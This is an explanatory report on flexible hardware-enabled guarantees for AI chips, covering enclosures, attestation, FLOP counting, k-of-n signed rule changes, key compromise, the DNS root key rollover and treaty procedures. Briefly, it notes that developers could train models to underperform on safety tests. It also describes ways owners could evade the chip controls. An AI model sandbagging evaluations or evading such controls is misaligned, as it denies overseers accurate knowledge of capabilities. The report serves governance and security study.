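# Changing the Rules Enforced by AI Chips: Amendment Procedures for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

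## Chips whose rules can be changed after sale

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed security system for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small secure processor, called the guarantee processor, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done or block work that breaks a set of rules. The rules would be software, so an authorized group could replace them years after the chips left the factory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the system mainly for agreements between rival states, which have no inspector they would all trust. In its most ambitious form, a quorum of states would sign each new set of rules and chips around the world would enforce it, so whoever controlled the signing would control what the chips may do.

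### The accelerator, the guarantee processor and the enclosure

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once, mostly to multiply large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, are the best-known kind. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, networked in a data center and working together for weeks or months.

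Accelerators are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and the arithmetic that chips perform can be counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that data and algorithms lack these properties. The supply chain is also narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A requirement on these companies would reach nearly every new frontier chip. It would not by itself reach the frontier chips already in use, which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate at 20.2 million.

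In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. Data and instructions pass through the processor, or through a buffer it can read, so it has a record of what goes in and out and can hold traffic back. It also encrypts outgoing data so only approved recipients can read it. Because the processor is far simpler than an accelerator, its designers could publish its whole design for rival governments to examine, while the accelerator's maker kept its own secrets.

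The enclosure is meant to stop the chip's owner from cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit or reading its secret keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one version with a fine conductive mesh running through its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, and a battery keeps them working if someone cuts the power. A break in the mesh sets off a response, which might erase the keys and might also destroy the accelerator with a surge from charged capacitors.

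How strong the enclosure must be depends on its purpose. An enclosure used to prove past conduct only has to show damage that inspectors will find later. One that enforces rules on future work is much harder to build, because it has to disable the accelerator before the owner can get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per chip difficult to estimate.

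### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Firmware is the code that operates a device, beneath the programs its user installs. The guarantee processor's firmware would contain the logic for checking rules, and the rules the processor enforces at a given time are its ruleset. Changing the ruleset means loading new firmware or a new settings file, so the device must verify that the change is authorized.

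Public-key signatures let a chip check who approved a new set of rules. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software computes a short digest of the file, called a hash, and combines it with the private key to make a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. If a single character of the file changes, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. Phones check updates from their manufacturers this way. A flexHEG chip would carry the public keys of several approvers, such as states, and would accept new rules only with enough of their signatures. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved that exact file, not that the rules are wise or that the code does what its sponsors promised.

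Remote attestation uses the same mathematics, but here the chip does the signing. The guarantee processor has its own private key, which never leaves the enclosure. When an outsider asks what the chip is running, the processor signs a statement containing the hash of its current firmware and ruleset, and the outsider checks the signature against the chip's public key. Each request includes a fresh random number so that the owner can't replay an old answer. Attestation fails if the owner extracts the private key, because a forger could then sign any statement as if it came from the chip. Commercial chips already have a version of attestation. The H100, as Ansari notes, carries keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture. But this version serves customers of shared cloud computers, and a government with physical access to the chip is a much stronger opponent than a cloud operator trying to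 snoop on customers.

### Compute thresholds and a rule to amend

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as additions or multiplications. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than this has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts the presumption. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Developers supply the compute figures themselves, and Ansari finds no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or Britain.

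A chip that counts only its own operations cannot detect that a training run has crossed the threshold. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's peak speed as about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations, while 10,000 chips would need about six days. Real runs take longer because chips run below peak speed. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor therefore attaches a log to the data it sends, listing how much computation every contributing chip has done. The receiving processor merges that log with its own.

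The log has to count each chip's operations separately, because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000. Even for a million chips, the separate entries would take only about 30 megabytes.

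A developer could still cheat by stopping below the threshold and feeding the partly trained model back in as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for incoming data or having the chips delay it. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by repeated restarts.

An international agreement might use chips to enforce a rule that no training run may exceed 10^25 FLOP unless the model has passed a specified safety test. After a few years, some members might want to tighten the rule by lowering the threshold or making the test harder, while others want to keep it as it is. The threshold comes from the EU, and the rule is similar to one that Aarne and Petrie (2025) use as an illustration in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Counting FLOP is easier to automate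 than safety testing, because a developer can train a model to underperform on a test, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem.

### Verification, enforced rules and discretionary control

The same hardware could serve an agreement in three ways, which put power in different hands.

With verification, the chip only proves what it did. Guarantee processors combine their records into a claim such as "this model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train", sign it, and reveal nothing else. A laboratory could skip the safety test, and its chips would keep working. Its government would then have no proof of compliance, and other members would have to respond by political or economic means, or by dropping their own restraint.

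With an enforced ruleset, the chip blocks forbidden work. The guarantee processors would block the operation that would take the run past 10^25 FLOP unless they had proof of a passed test. Nobody would have to discover or punish a violation, which matters if the violator is a terrorist group that does not fear punishment or a state strong enough to withstand it.

Discretionary enforcement lets an authority restrict a particular chip or user. For example, a government might decline to renew the operating license for one laboratory's machines. This is useful when the chip cannot detect the reason for the restriction, such as theft or a customer's criminal plans.

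Verification adds the least coercive power because the owner knows what the chip is proving and can refuse to supply the proof, though a government may compel its own companies to supply it. Discretionary enforcement adds a great deal, and the obvious abuse is to single out an opponent. A common ruleset protects against that because everyone gets the same rules, but Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets them can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the devices.

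The effect of tightening the example rule depends on which arrangement is used. Under verification, members amend a text and perhaps update the software that produces the proofs. A state that voted against the change can refuse to comply and accept the political consequences, while its chips run as before. Under discretionary enforcement, the harm comes from refusing permission to a particular user, so the main question is who may issue permissions. The amendment procedure gives power over everyone only under an enforced ruleset. Once enough approvers have signed the lower threshold and the chips have loaded it, it binds the machines of states that opposed it, and those of companies and countries that never had a vote. If the proposal falls one signature short, the looser rule remains on every chip, including those of members who think it dangerous.

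Aarne and Petrie see an advantage in binding rules, which no member could abandon overnight because none could rewrite them alone. A state with its own chip industry could leave only gradually, by making chips without the mechanism. They still think an agreement built on verification would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the underlying risks. Under binding rules, they argue, one state could secretly find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign any change, so that only its rivals stayed bound. Under verification, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected a breach. This argument assumes that one state can block a change by withholding its signature, so its strength depends a good deal on the voting rule.

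Hard rules can be combined with verified test results, and for some purposes they must be. A chip searching for flaws in a computer system performs the same calculations whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no on-chip rule can distinguish the two uses. Aarne and Petrie suggest hard rules for the most dangerous kinds of training and verified test results for the rest.

### From the 2024 memo to the hardware of 2026

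The concept comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) set two requirements. It should be infeasible to bypass the check without wrecking the chip, even through sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo suggested that such chips could enforce multilateral rules reliably enough to make chip registries, location tracking and human inspectors unnecessary. It also predicted that a concerted research effort would produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

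An interim report published the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), outlined a procedure for amending the rules. A quorum of authorized parties signs each update, chips must install one at regular intervals, such as every three months, or stop working, and owners can always fall back on a minimal set of permitted uses. The report argued that the rules should be changeable because nobody can predict which ones a fast-moving technology will need. It also described a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the full security requirements. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) emphasized owners' interests, including security that leaves no channel for covert surveillance.

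The three April 2025 reports, commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cover the overall concept, the engineering and the international uses, and are more cautious than the memo. Petrie and colleagues concluded that chips probably could not check every important rule automatically, and that complete trust in an untried device would be unjustified. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Petrie and colleagues therefore treated the enforced ruleset as one option among several. They also doubted that early versions could permanently limit what future rules may contain, which was another of Dalrymple's aims.

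The hardware is still at an early stage. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and classed both flexHEG verification and on-chip counting of computation as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that relies on detailed measurements of power use, so the rating is slightly harsh if read literally, but it is fair for equipment that has to withstand a hostile government. In an undated essay, the think tank IFP proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would still have to develop into a product.

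Deployment would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker starts work. If work started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034, well past their own target of large-scale deployment by 2027. Replacing a server's network card with a secured version, or rewriting the firmware of existing chips, would be quicker, but these safeguards would be easier to defeat. Some simpler controls, such as location checks on today's chips, are closer to use. Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that US policymakers are considering these checks to combat smuggling.

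The international regime is likewise only a proposal. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight published plans for international AI agreements, of which four include on-chip verification and four include kill switches. Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", to joint approval of training runs, in which several parties must sign before a large run can start. No prototype of joint approval exists, and its designers have not decided who would sign, how the signatories would manage their keys, or what happens when one does not respond.

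## How a chip checks that a rule change is authorized

The usual proposal is k-of-n approval, in which the chip stores a list of n approvers and a number k, and a rule change is valid once at least k of them have signed it. Aarne and Petrie expect whoever assembles the device to store the approvers' public keys in the processor, so each chip would leave the factory with its first list.

### Counting the signatures

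Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a short piece of pseudocode. An update arrives as a file with a batch of signatures, each labeled with the name of its supposed signer. The processor then takes these steps:

1. It computes the file's hash with a standard function, SHA-256.
2. It takes the signatures one at a time and skips any name that is not on its stored list.
3. It skips any name whose valid signature it has already counted.
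4. It checks the signature against the hash and the public key stored for that name. If the signature passes, the name joins the set of valid signers.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the set contains k names. If the signatures run out first, it refuses.

Suppose there are five approvers, A to E, and k is 4. Someone submits an update with six signatures that would lower the training-run threshold in the example rule from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

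| Name on the signature | Result of the check | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 1 |
| B | Passes | 2 |
| A | Duplicate, skipped | 2 |
| F | Not on the list, skipped | 2 |
| C | Passes | 3 |
| D | Forged, fails | 3 |

E has sent nothing. The processor has found only three valid signers, so it rejects the update and the threshold stays at 10^25. If D later signs the same file, the count reaches four and every chip that receives the file will accept it, including the chips in E's data centers. The procedure cannot record a vote against a change, so a refusal by E has the same effect as a late signature. The blocking share here is two, because any two approvers can stop a change by not signing.

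The processor crosses off a name only after verifying a signature from it, so the forgery in D's name does not prevent D from signing later. If the code crossed off each name before checking the signature, anyone could stop D from signing by submitting a fake first. The list and the value of k must also come from the chip's own memory, because anyone could get an update accepted if it supplied its own list.

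A superseded ruleset still has its four genuine signatures and would pass the signature check, so the chip also needs rollback protection. Petrie and Aarne describe devices that keep a version number in secure memory and run only firmware with a higher version number. An attacker with physical access can also replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the instant it tests the signature, so that a bad signature passes. A common defense is to repeat the test several times and look for inconsistent results.

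### Different bars for different changes

With a single value of k, a small adjustment needs as many approvals as a complete rewrite. Petrie and Aarne suggest tiered thresholds instead. A smaller majority could change a settings file as long as the new values stayed within a preset range, while a change to the whole system would need a supermajority.

In the example, the approvers might let any three of the five set the threshold between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The update that failed with three signatures would then pass despite D and E's objections. A, B and C would still need a fourth signature to lower the threshold to 10^24, replace the safety test or change how chips count operations.

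The processor has to work out for itself which tier an update belongs to, since the update's sponsors could mislabel it. This is easiest if the settings file contains only numbers, because the processor can then compare the proposed threshold with the permitted range and require three signatures if it falls inside the range or four if it falls outside. The processor could handle a higher pass mark for the safety test the same way, but a new test requires new code and so belongs in the higher tier.

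The limits of the range belong there too, or three approvers could widen the range and then move the threshold past the original limits. It also helps to make the limits fixed amounts. If the rule instead let three approvers cut the threshold by up to half each time, four successive cuts would take it from 10^25 to about 6 × 10^23. Whoever sets the range therefore holds much of the power in a tiered system. A range that reached down to 10^23 would let three approvers restrict training runs a hundred times smaller than the present threshold.

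### Changing who may sign

An update can also change how the chip accepts later updates. In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update could add or remove approvers, change k, or rearrange the tiers. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum" and wants it so that a regime can start with one or a few states and later become multilateral without new hardware.

For example, the first chips might trust only A, with k set to 1. A signs an update that adds B and C to the list and raises k to 2. Chips that have loaded this update ignore orders signed by A alone. Later, two of the three sign an update that adds D and E and raises k to 4. The chips accept it because two signatures are enough under the rule already in force.

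However, A keeps sole control over each chip, such as one still in a warehouse, until someone loads the update onto it. B and C would therefore want attestations from deployed chips before relying on their new votes. They would also need rollback protection, because without it A could return its own chips to the original list.

The same mechanism can shrink the group of approvers. Suppose there are five approvers and k is 4. A, B, C and D could sign an update that removes E and lowers k to 3. A, B and C could then remove D and lower k to 2, after which A and B could remove C. Two states would then control rules that once took four signatures to change, and every update would have passed the check. C and D could protect themselves by insisting that k stay at 4 when E is removed, but that would not help E, whose signature the chips would no longer count.

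This makes a change of quorum more dangerous than an unwise threshold. If four of the five approvers set the threshold badly, all five can vote again next year, but if the four remove E, E can no longer vote for its own reinstatement. The four need to agree only once, and their agreement might result from a passing quarrel, a bribe or a stolen key.

The obvious remedy is to require more signatures for changes to the quorum. If all five approvers must sign any change to the list, k or the tiers, none of them can be removed without consenting. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration already has this protection, because every approver must sign every rule change.

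In a tiered system, the stricter signature requirement must also apply to changes to the code that checks signatures. Otherwise, four approvers who are allowed to change the firmware could install a version that no longer requires the fifth signature. A processor cannot reliably determine whether new code weakens the check, so designers would have to either keep the check in a separate component that ordinary updates cannot change or require all five signatures for every firmware change.

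However, unanimity lets one member keep out newcomers and stops the others from expelling a state that has broken the agreement. A compromise would be to let four approvers change the quorum after a delay of, say, six months. The member facing removal could use that time to bargain or move its work to other chips, though it would still lose its vote at the end. A permanent minimum for k would be a firmer commitment, but Petrie and Aarne point out that this needs logic that no update can modify.

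### Lost, stolen and coerced keys

Petrie and Aarne's account of the update process does not cover approvers who lose control of their keys. If k of n approvers must sign, the rules can be changed until more than n − k keys are lost. When four of five must sign, losing one key lets each of the other four approvers veto any change. Losing a second makes all rule changes impossible, including one to replace the missing keys. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, where everyone must sign, losing a single key would block all changes, although a majority could still keep the existing rules running.

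Theft, unlike loss, makes a change easier to authorize. A thief acting alone needs k keys, but one with allies among the keyholders needs fewer. If A, B and C want a change that needs four signatures, stealing D's key is enough. Raising k makes theft less useful but loss more damaging, so no value of k protects against both.

The chip cannot distinguish a signature made under threat from one made freely. An approver can reduce the risk by dividing control of its key among several officials who must act together, so that a coercer has to threaten all of them. This helps little after a coup, when the new rulers may control the whole ministry and other members may dispute their right to sign.

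Replacing a key is easy while its owner still has it. E signs a message naming the new key, and the chips check the signature against the old key. A thief with a copy of E's key can do the same, possibly before E does. If E has lost the key altogether, the other four could vouch for a new one, but the chips could not confirm that E chose it. The four could install their own key under E's name, effectively removing E while leaving its name on the list.

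E could avoid depending on the others by registering a backup key in advance and storing it elsewhere. The chips would accept the backup only to name E's next signing key. If every change to the list needs all five signatures, an exception like this is essential, because E cannot sign with a key it no longer has.

A large enough quantum computer could also compromise all the keys at once. It could calculate private keys from public ones in the most widely used signature schemes, RSA and those based on elliptic curves. An attacker with one could sign for all five approvers, so a high k would offer no protection. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer quantum-resistant signatures, and add that AI could plausibly speed up progress in quantum computing. Dalrymple wants chips to include the best available hardware for post-quantum cryptography from the start, because the chips might need it while still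 in use. Quantum-resistant schemes have had less scrutiny than the older ones, so a cautious design might require each approver to sign with one scheme of each kind.

### Proving that a party did not sign

D's signature on a file proves that D signed it. It is much harder to prove that D did not sign some other file, such as a conflicting order meant for a few of its own data centers. Nobody else may have seen that file, so its absence from the public record proves little. Petrie and Aarne think that proving D signed no such file would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains D's private key.

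Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs, though they leave the details to further research. If D has published items 1 to 7, and the device attests that its counter stands at 7, then the device has signed nothing else. D could still sign in secret with a copy of the key held outside the device, so every device that holds a spare copy must be accounted for too. A backup key that can only name a successor makes this less of a problem, because D cannot use it to sign rules.

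### Replacing the internet's root key

The internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses, offers some evidence on changing a key that very many devices trust. Machines called resolvers look up the addresses, and many check signatures on the answers to make sure nobody has altered them. All of these signatures depend on one key at the top of the system, the root key-signing key. A resolver that checks signatures must already have that key's public half, much as a flexHEG chip must already have its approvers' keys.

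The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the private half of the root key through its IANA department. About four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside "Trusted Community Representatives" meet to sign a set of working keys with it. Those keys then sign the root's data for three months. An approver of chip rules could likewise keep its main key in a vault and delegate routine signing to short-lived keys. Without such delegation, Dalrymple's suggestion that policies might change as often as every ten minutes would hardly be practical.

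The ceremonies also allow personnel to change. In April 2024 IANA replaced two of the people who hold shares of a recovery key and generated a new root key the next day. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of root key management without an exception. But this is shared control within one organization. A resolver receives a single signature and relies on ICANN's account of how many people took part, whereas a k-of-n chip checks each approver directly.

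*Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) explains that no key should stay in use forever, because a longer life gives attackers more time to break it. Slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, describe how the DNS root key is replaced. ICANN first publishes the new key in a set of keys signed with the old one. Later it signs with the new key instead, and it revokes and removes the old one. Resolvers that update themselves trust the new key only after seeing it for 30 days, which gives ICANN time to react if a thief has used the old key to introduce a false successor. Other resolvers get the new key through software updates.

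ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it by a year. *Root Zone KSK Roll What Happened and Why It Matters* attributes the delay to unexpected data from resolvers. ICANN could only partly tell which resolvers were ready because, as Huston explains, nobody could design an address lookup that would succeed only if the resolver had already loaded the new key. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018 with little disruption.

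ICANN had intended to replace the key every three years, but the second replacement came eight years after the first because the pandemic restricted attendance at ceremonies and a move to new security hardware forced ICANN to generate another key. This time IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) gave software makers more than two years' notice. ICANN found that by 2026 over 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

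The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of trouble on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. One case was a year-old ASUS router whose latest firmware, released that August, still trusted only the old key. In *ASUS missed the key*, Niiranen (2026) found that the router rejected genuine answers, so Reddit's main address worked but its image servers did not. Domain Brief found no large disruption, though its article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers failed to deliver email.

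The two replacements are good evidence that a planned change of key can reach a very large number of devices. They are much weaker evidence that rival states could replace a stolen key quickly, since ICANN had years to prepare and no opponent trying to stop it. The router's owner also had remedies that a chip's owner would lack, such as switching to another resolver or turning off the signature check. A flexHEG chip with an outdated list might reject every later update until its ruleset expired.

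In other respects, replacing keys would be easier with chips. They could attest to the list of keys they hold, so the approvers could count how many chips were ready before retiring a key, at least among those that respond. With k-of-n approval, the approvers could also replace one key at a time. Suppose updates need signatures from four of five approvers, and a chip misses the update that changes E's key. The chip will still accept the next update if A, B, C and D sign it, and that update can include E's new key. If all five had to sign, the chip would reject it.

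A chip that has spent years in storage is harder to update, because the approvers may have replaced every key on its list. Its owner would have to load each key change in order, since each is signed only with keys from the previous list. Anyone who obtained four retired keys could therefore sign false updates for stored chips. ICANN plans to revoke the old DNS root key on 11 January 2027, and IANA has scheduled its deletion for April.

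ICANN's next key replacement will also change the signature scheme. The proposal drew 12 submissions, which ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes as ranging from broad support to technical concerns. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will generate a key for ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, in 2027 and phase out the RSA key in 2029. Neither RSA nor ECDSA is quantum-resistant, so protecting the root against quantum computers will require another change of scheme.

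## Who proposes a rule change and who turns it into code

A guarantee processor cannot detect who wrote an update or which alternatives the approvers rejected, and an approver who receives a finished file can only sign it or refuse. Petrie and Aarne's update process starts when the approvers receive that file, so an international agreement would have to specify who proposes a change and who turns it into code. Several kinds of body could carry out each step.

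| Step | Who could do it | What power it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any member, a council, a technical secretariat | Choosing which changes the approvers consider |
| Technical assessment | A secretariat, national laboratories, chip makers | Judging which options are dangerous or feasible |
| Legal text | Diplomats, a council's lawyers | Deciding what to make precise and what to leave vague |
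| Code | A secretariat, chip makers, one member's engineers | Settling every case the text leaves open |
| Testing | A secretariat, rival members, outside specialists | Choosing the cases that the code must get right |
| Publication | A secretariat, each approver | Deciding what outsiders can check, and when |
| Independent review | Each approver's own experts | Delaying or refusing a signature |

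### The right to propose

If any member can propose a change, nobody can keep a subject off the agenda, but the approvers may receive more drafts than their experts can assess. A body with the sole right to propose can filter out weak drafts, but it can also choose the version it prefers among those the approvers would accept. Suppose the approvers would accept any threshold between 2 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP rather than keep the current 10^25. The proposer could then choose any limit in that fourfold range.

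Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full procedure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and restrict research that advances toward superintelligence. It has no procedure for signing firmware because it relies at first on inspectors in monitored data centers. Its institutions could still fill the roles in the table.

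Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Technical Body. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the Council can end the appointment early. Council members also fund the regular budget, so the Technical Body would depend on the governments it advises for both its leadership and its money.

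The Technical Body handles changes to thresholds and technical definitions, but the draft is inconsistent about whether it can make them itself. Under Article III it "proposes" changes, while under Articles IV and XIV it can make them, subject to a Council veto. If changes take effect unless the Council vetoes them, officials gain power when the Council is inattentive, but if the Council has to approve changes, either government can block them by doing nothing.

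In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. To enforce such an order, chips would need a tier of short-lived rules that require only the Director-General's signature. They would also need some way to stop the Director-General from signing the same order again on day 31.

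Changes to the treaty's purposes or governance structure require an amendment under Article XIV. Only the Council can propose one. It must send the text to all members with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. Other members can submit recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but under the article two governments are enough. The Council must invite all members to a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot make amendments. Scher and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention also separates amendments from technical changes.

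### The case for few decision-makers

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty will be most responsive if few parties must agree to change it. They also think the Council should reflect where power over AI lies, since no agreement would work without both the United States and China. Consensus between the two would make it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure. The Council could admit more members later, invite other states to its discussions, and share sensitive information with them.

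A state outside the Council would have to place its larger chip clusters under monitoring, obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors for mid-sized training runs, and obey later rule changes on which it had no vote. The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, which would especially hurt Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Every member would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research, but Council members could veto that division's decisions too.

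Besides being unfair, this exclusion could weaken the agreement. Gomes argues that the main limit on governing AI through hardware is adoption, not technical feasibility. Aarne and Petrie expect smaller states to be hard to recruit if only major powers approve the rules, and suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one collective approver. Scher and colleagues would rely more on access to chips, security benefits and, if necessary, sanctions.

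The argument from speed is strongest for emergency changes. It does little to justify letting only the Council propose amendments, because other members could propose them without having the power to decide on them. The Council could still reject a bad proposal quickly, but it would have to do so openly.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

Letting more parties propose changes creates a problem when several versions compete. Suppose members A, B and C decide by majority vote which version of the example rule to send for signature. They could lower the threshold from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, make the safety test harder, or change nothing.

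A wants a stricter rule and cares most about the threshold. B would accept a harder test, but many of its developers train models just below 10^25 FLOP, so a lower threshold is its worst outcome. C wants no change, but would prefer a lower threshold to a harder test, which it fears would expose its developers' secrets.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lower threshold | Harder test | No change |
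| B | Harder test | No change | Lower threshold |
| C | No change | Lower threshold | Harder test |

A majority prefers the lower threshold to the harder test, the harder test to no change, and no change to the lower threshold. This cycle is adapted from an example in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025). If the chair puts two versions to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the results are as follows:

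| First vote | Winner | Opponent in second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold or harder test | Lower threshold | No change | No change |
| Harder test or no change | Harder test | Lower threshold | Lower threshold |
| No change or lower threshold | No change | Harder test | Harder test |

The version that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the result by choosing the order, a power called agenda control. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) says the order may depend on the speaker, the government, the sequence in which proposals arrive, or a convention such as leaving the status quo until last. Here, that seemingly neutral convention leaves the rule unchanged, even though two of the three members prefer a harder test.

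Members can get a better result by planning ahead. In the first order, if A foresees that the lower threshold will lose the second vote, it can vote for the harder test at the start and get its second choice instead of its last. But if all three members plan this way, the three orders still lead to three different results.

The circle would disappear if the versions differed only in the threshold and each member preferred the number closest to its ideal. The middle member's favorite would then win regardless of the order of the votes. Packages that combine a threshold with a test or an exemption can still produce a circle.

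If the chips accept any rule signed by two of the three members, the members could keep replacing one rule with another. A and B could sign the harder test, A and C could replace it with the lower threshold, and B and C could then restore the old rule under a new version number. The members would need a rule about when they can reopen a question.

### Turning "training run" into a test

Once the members have chosen a version, programmers have to turn it into instructions for the guarantee processor. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. But a chip handles multiplications and data transfers, and many of the same operations occur when a finished model answers questions.

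Petrie and Aarne's FLOP counter doesn't need to recognize training, because it includes any computation that could have influenced an output. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it changes the rule. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to adjust a model's parameters and 4 × 10^24 to have an older model write practice problems for it. On a narrow reading of the legal definition, the run is below the 10^25 limit. If the problems pass directly from chip to chip, the counter reaches 1.2 × 10^25 and the chips block the run. Failed attempts at writing problems might not be counted if the chips never send them on.

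The programmers would also have to decide how much unexplained outside data a run may use and how to count operations on numbers of different lengths. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement could limit total operations, operations per second or a measure called total processing performance, and that it must specify which types of chip to track.

Other ways of checking a rule would give the programmers different powers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could scan for patterns typical of forbidden work. Someone would then have to decide how many permitted jobs to block to catch disguised forbidden ones. Chips could also accept work only through an approved software framework. Whoever maintained the framework could then ban a technique by leaving out the function it needs.

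Programmers have ended up deciding how to interpret rules in much simpler fields. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, and Robohub reports that even this rule required unexpected choices. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined the regulation of tachographs, which record drivers' working time, and found it so unclear that programmers were deciding what was legal. Much of the work of turning law into code is writing definitions. DAPRECO, a formal version of the European Union's data protection law, contains 271 obligations and 76 permissions but 619 rules defining what counts as what, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

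Better drafting would remove only some of this discretion. As *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) notes, legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous to avoid committing themselves. Two governments might agree to limit "training runs" because each reads the phrase differently. Code can implement only one reading, so their dispute would resurface among the engineers who write it.

Negotiators could prevent some of these disputes by approving a list of worked cases along with the text, including the practice-problem case, each marked as allowed or blocked. Some provisions would still need a person to apply them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code. If a rule required a model to be "reasonably safe", an evaluator would have to make that judgment and sign it, and the chip could check only the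 signature.

### Testing and review before signing

Testers would run the code on the agreed cases and then try to evade it. Petrie and Aarne recommend red-team testing, in which specialists attack a system as an opponent would. Rival members have the strongest motive to find flaws that favor the code's author, but a member that finds a flaw useful to itself may not report it, so each approver needs its own review. Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing automated checks would take four person-years for basic guarantees and ten or more for sophisticated ones. Most states could afford to write their own version for comparison, though they might struggle to find people who understand both the hardware and the law.

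Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from rival states review the design documents and source code together and question every decision. They also suggest having AI systems write the verification software and using at least as much computation to have other AI systems look for faults in it. This would help approvers with few specialists, provided the approvers did not all depend on the same model.

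Reviewers read source code, but approvers sign the compiled file that the chip will run. Each approver would have to compile the source itself and confirm that the result has the same hash as the file awaiting signature. Otherwise, whoever compiled that file could add something nobody had reviewed.

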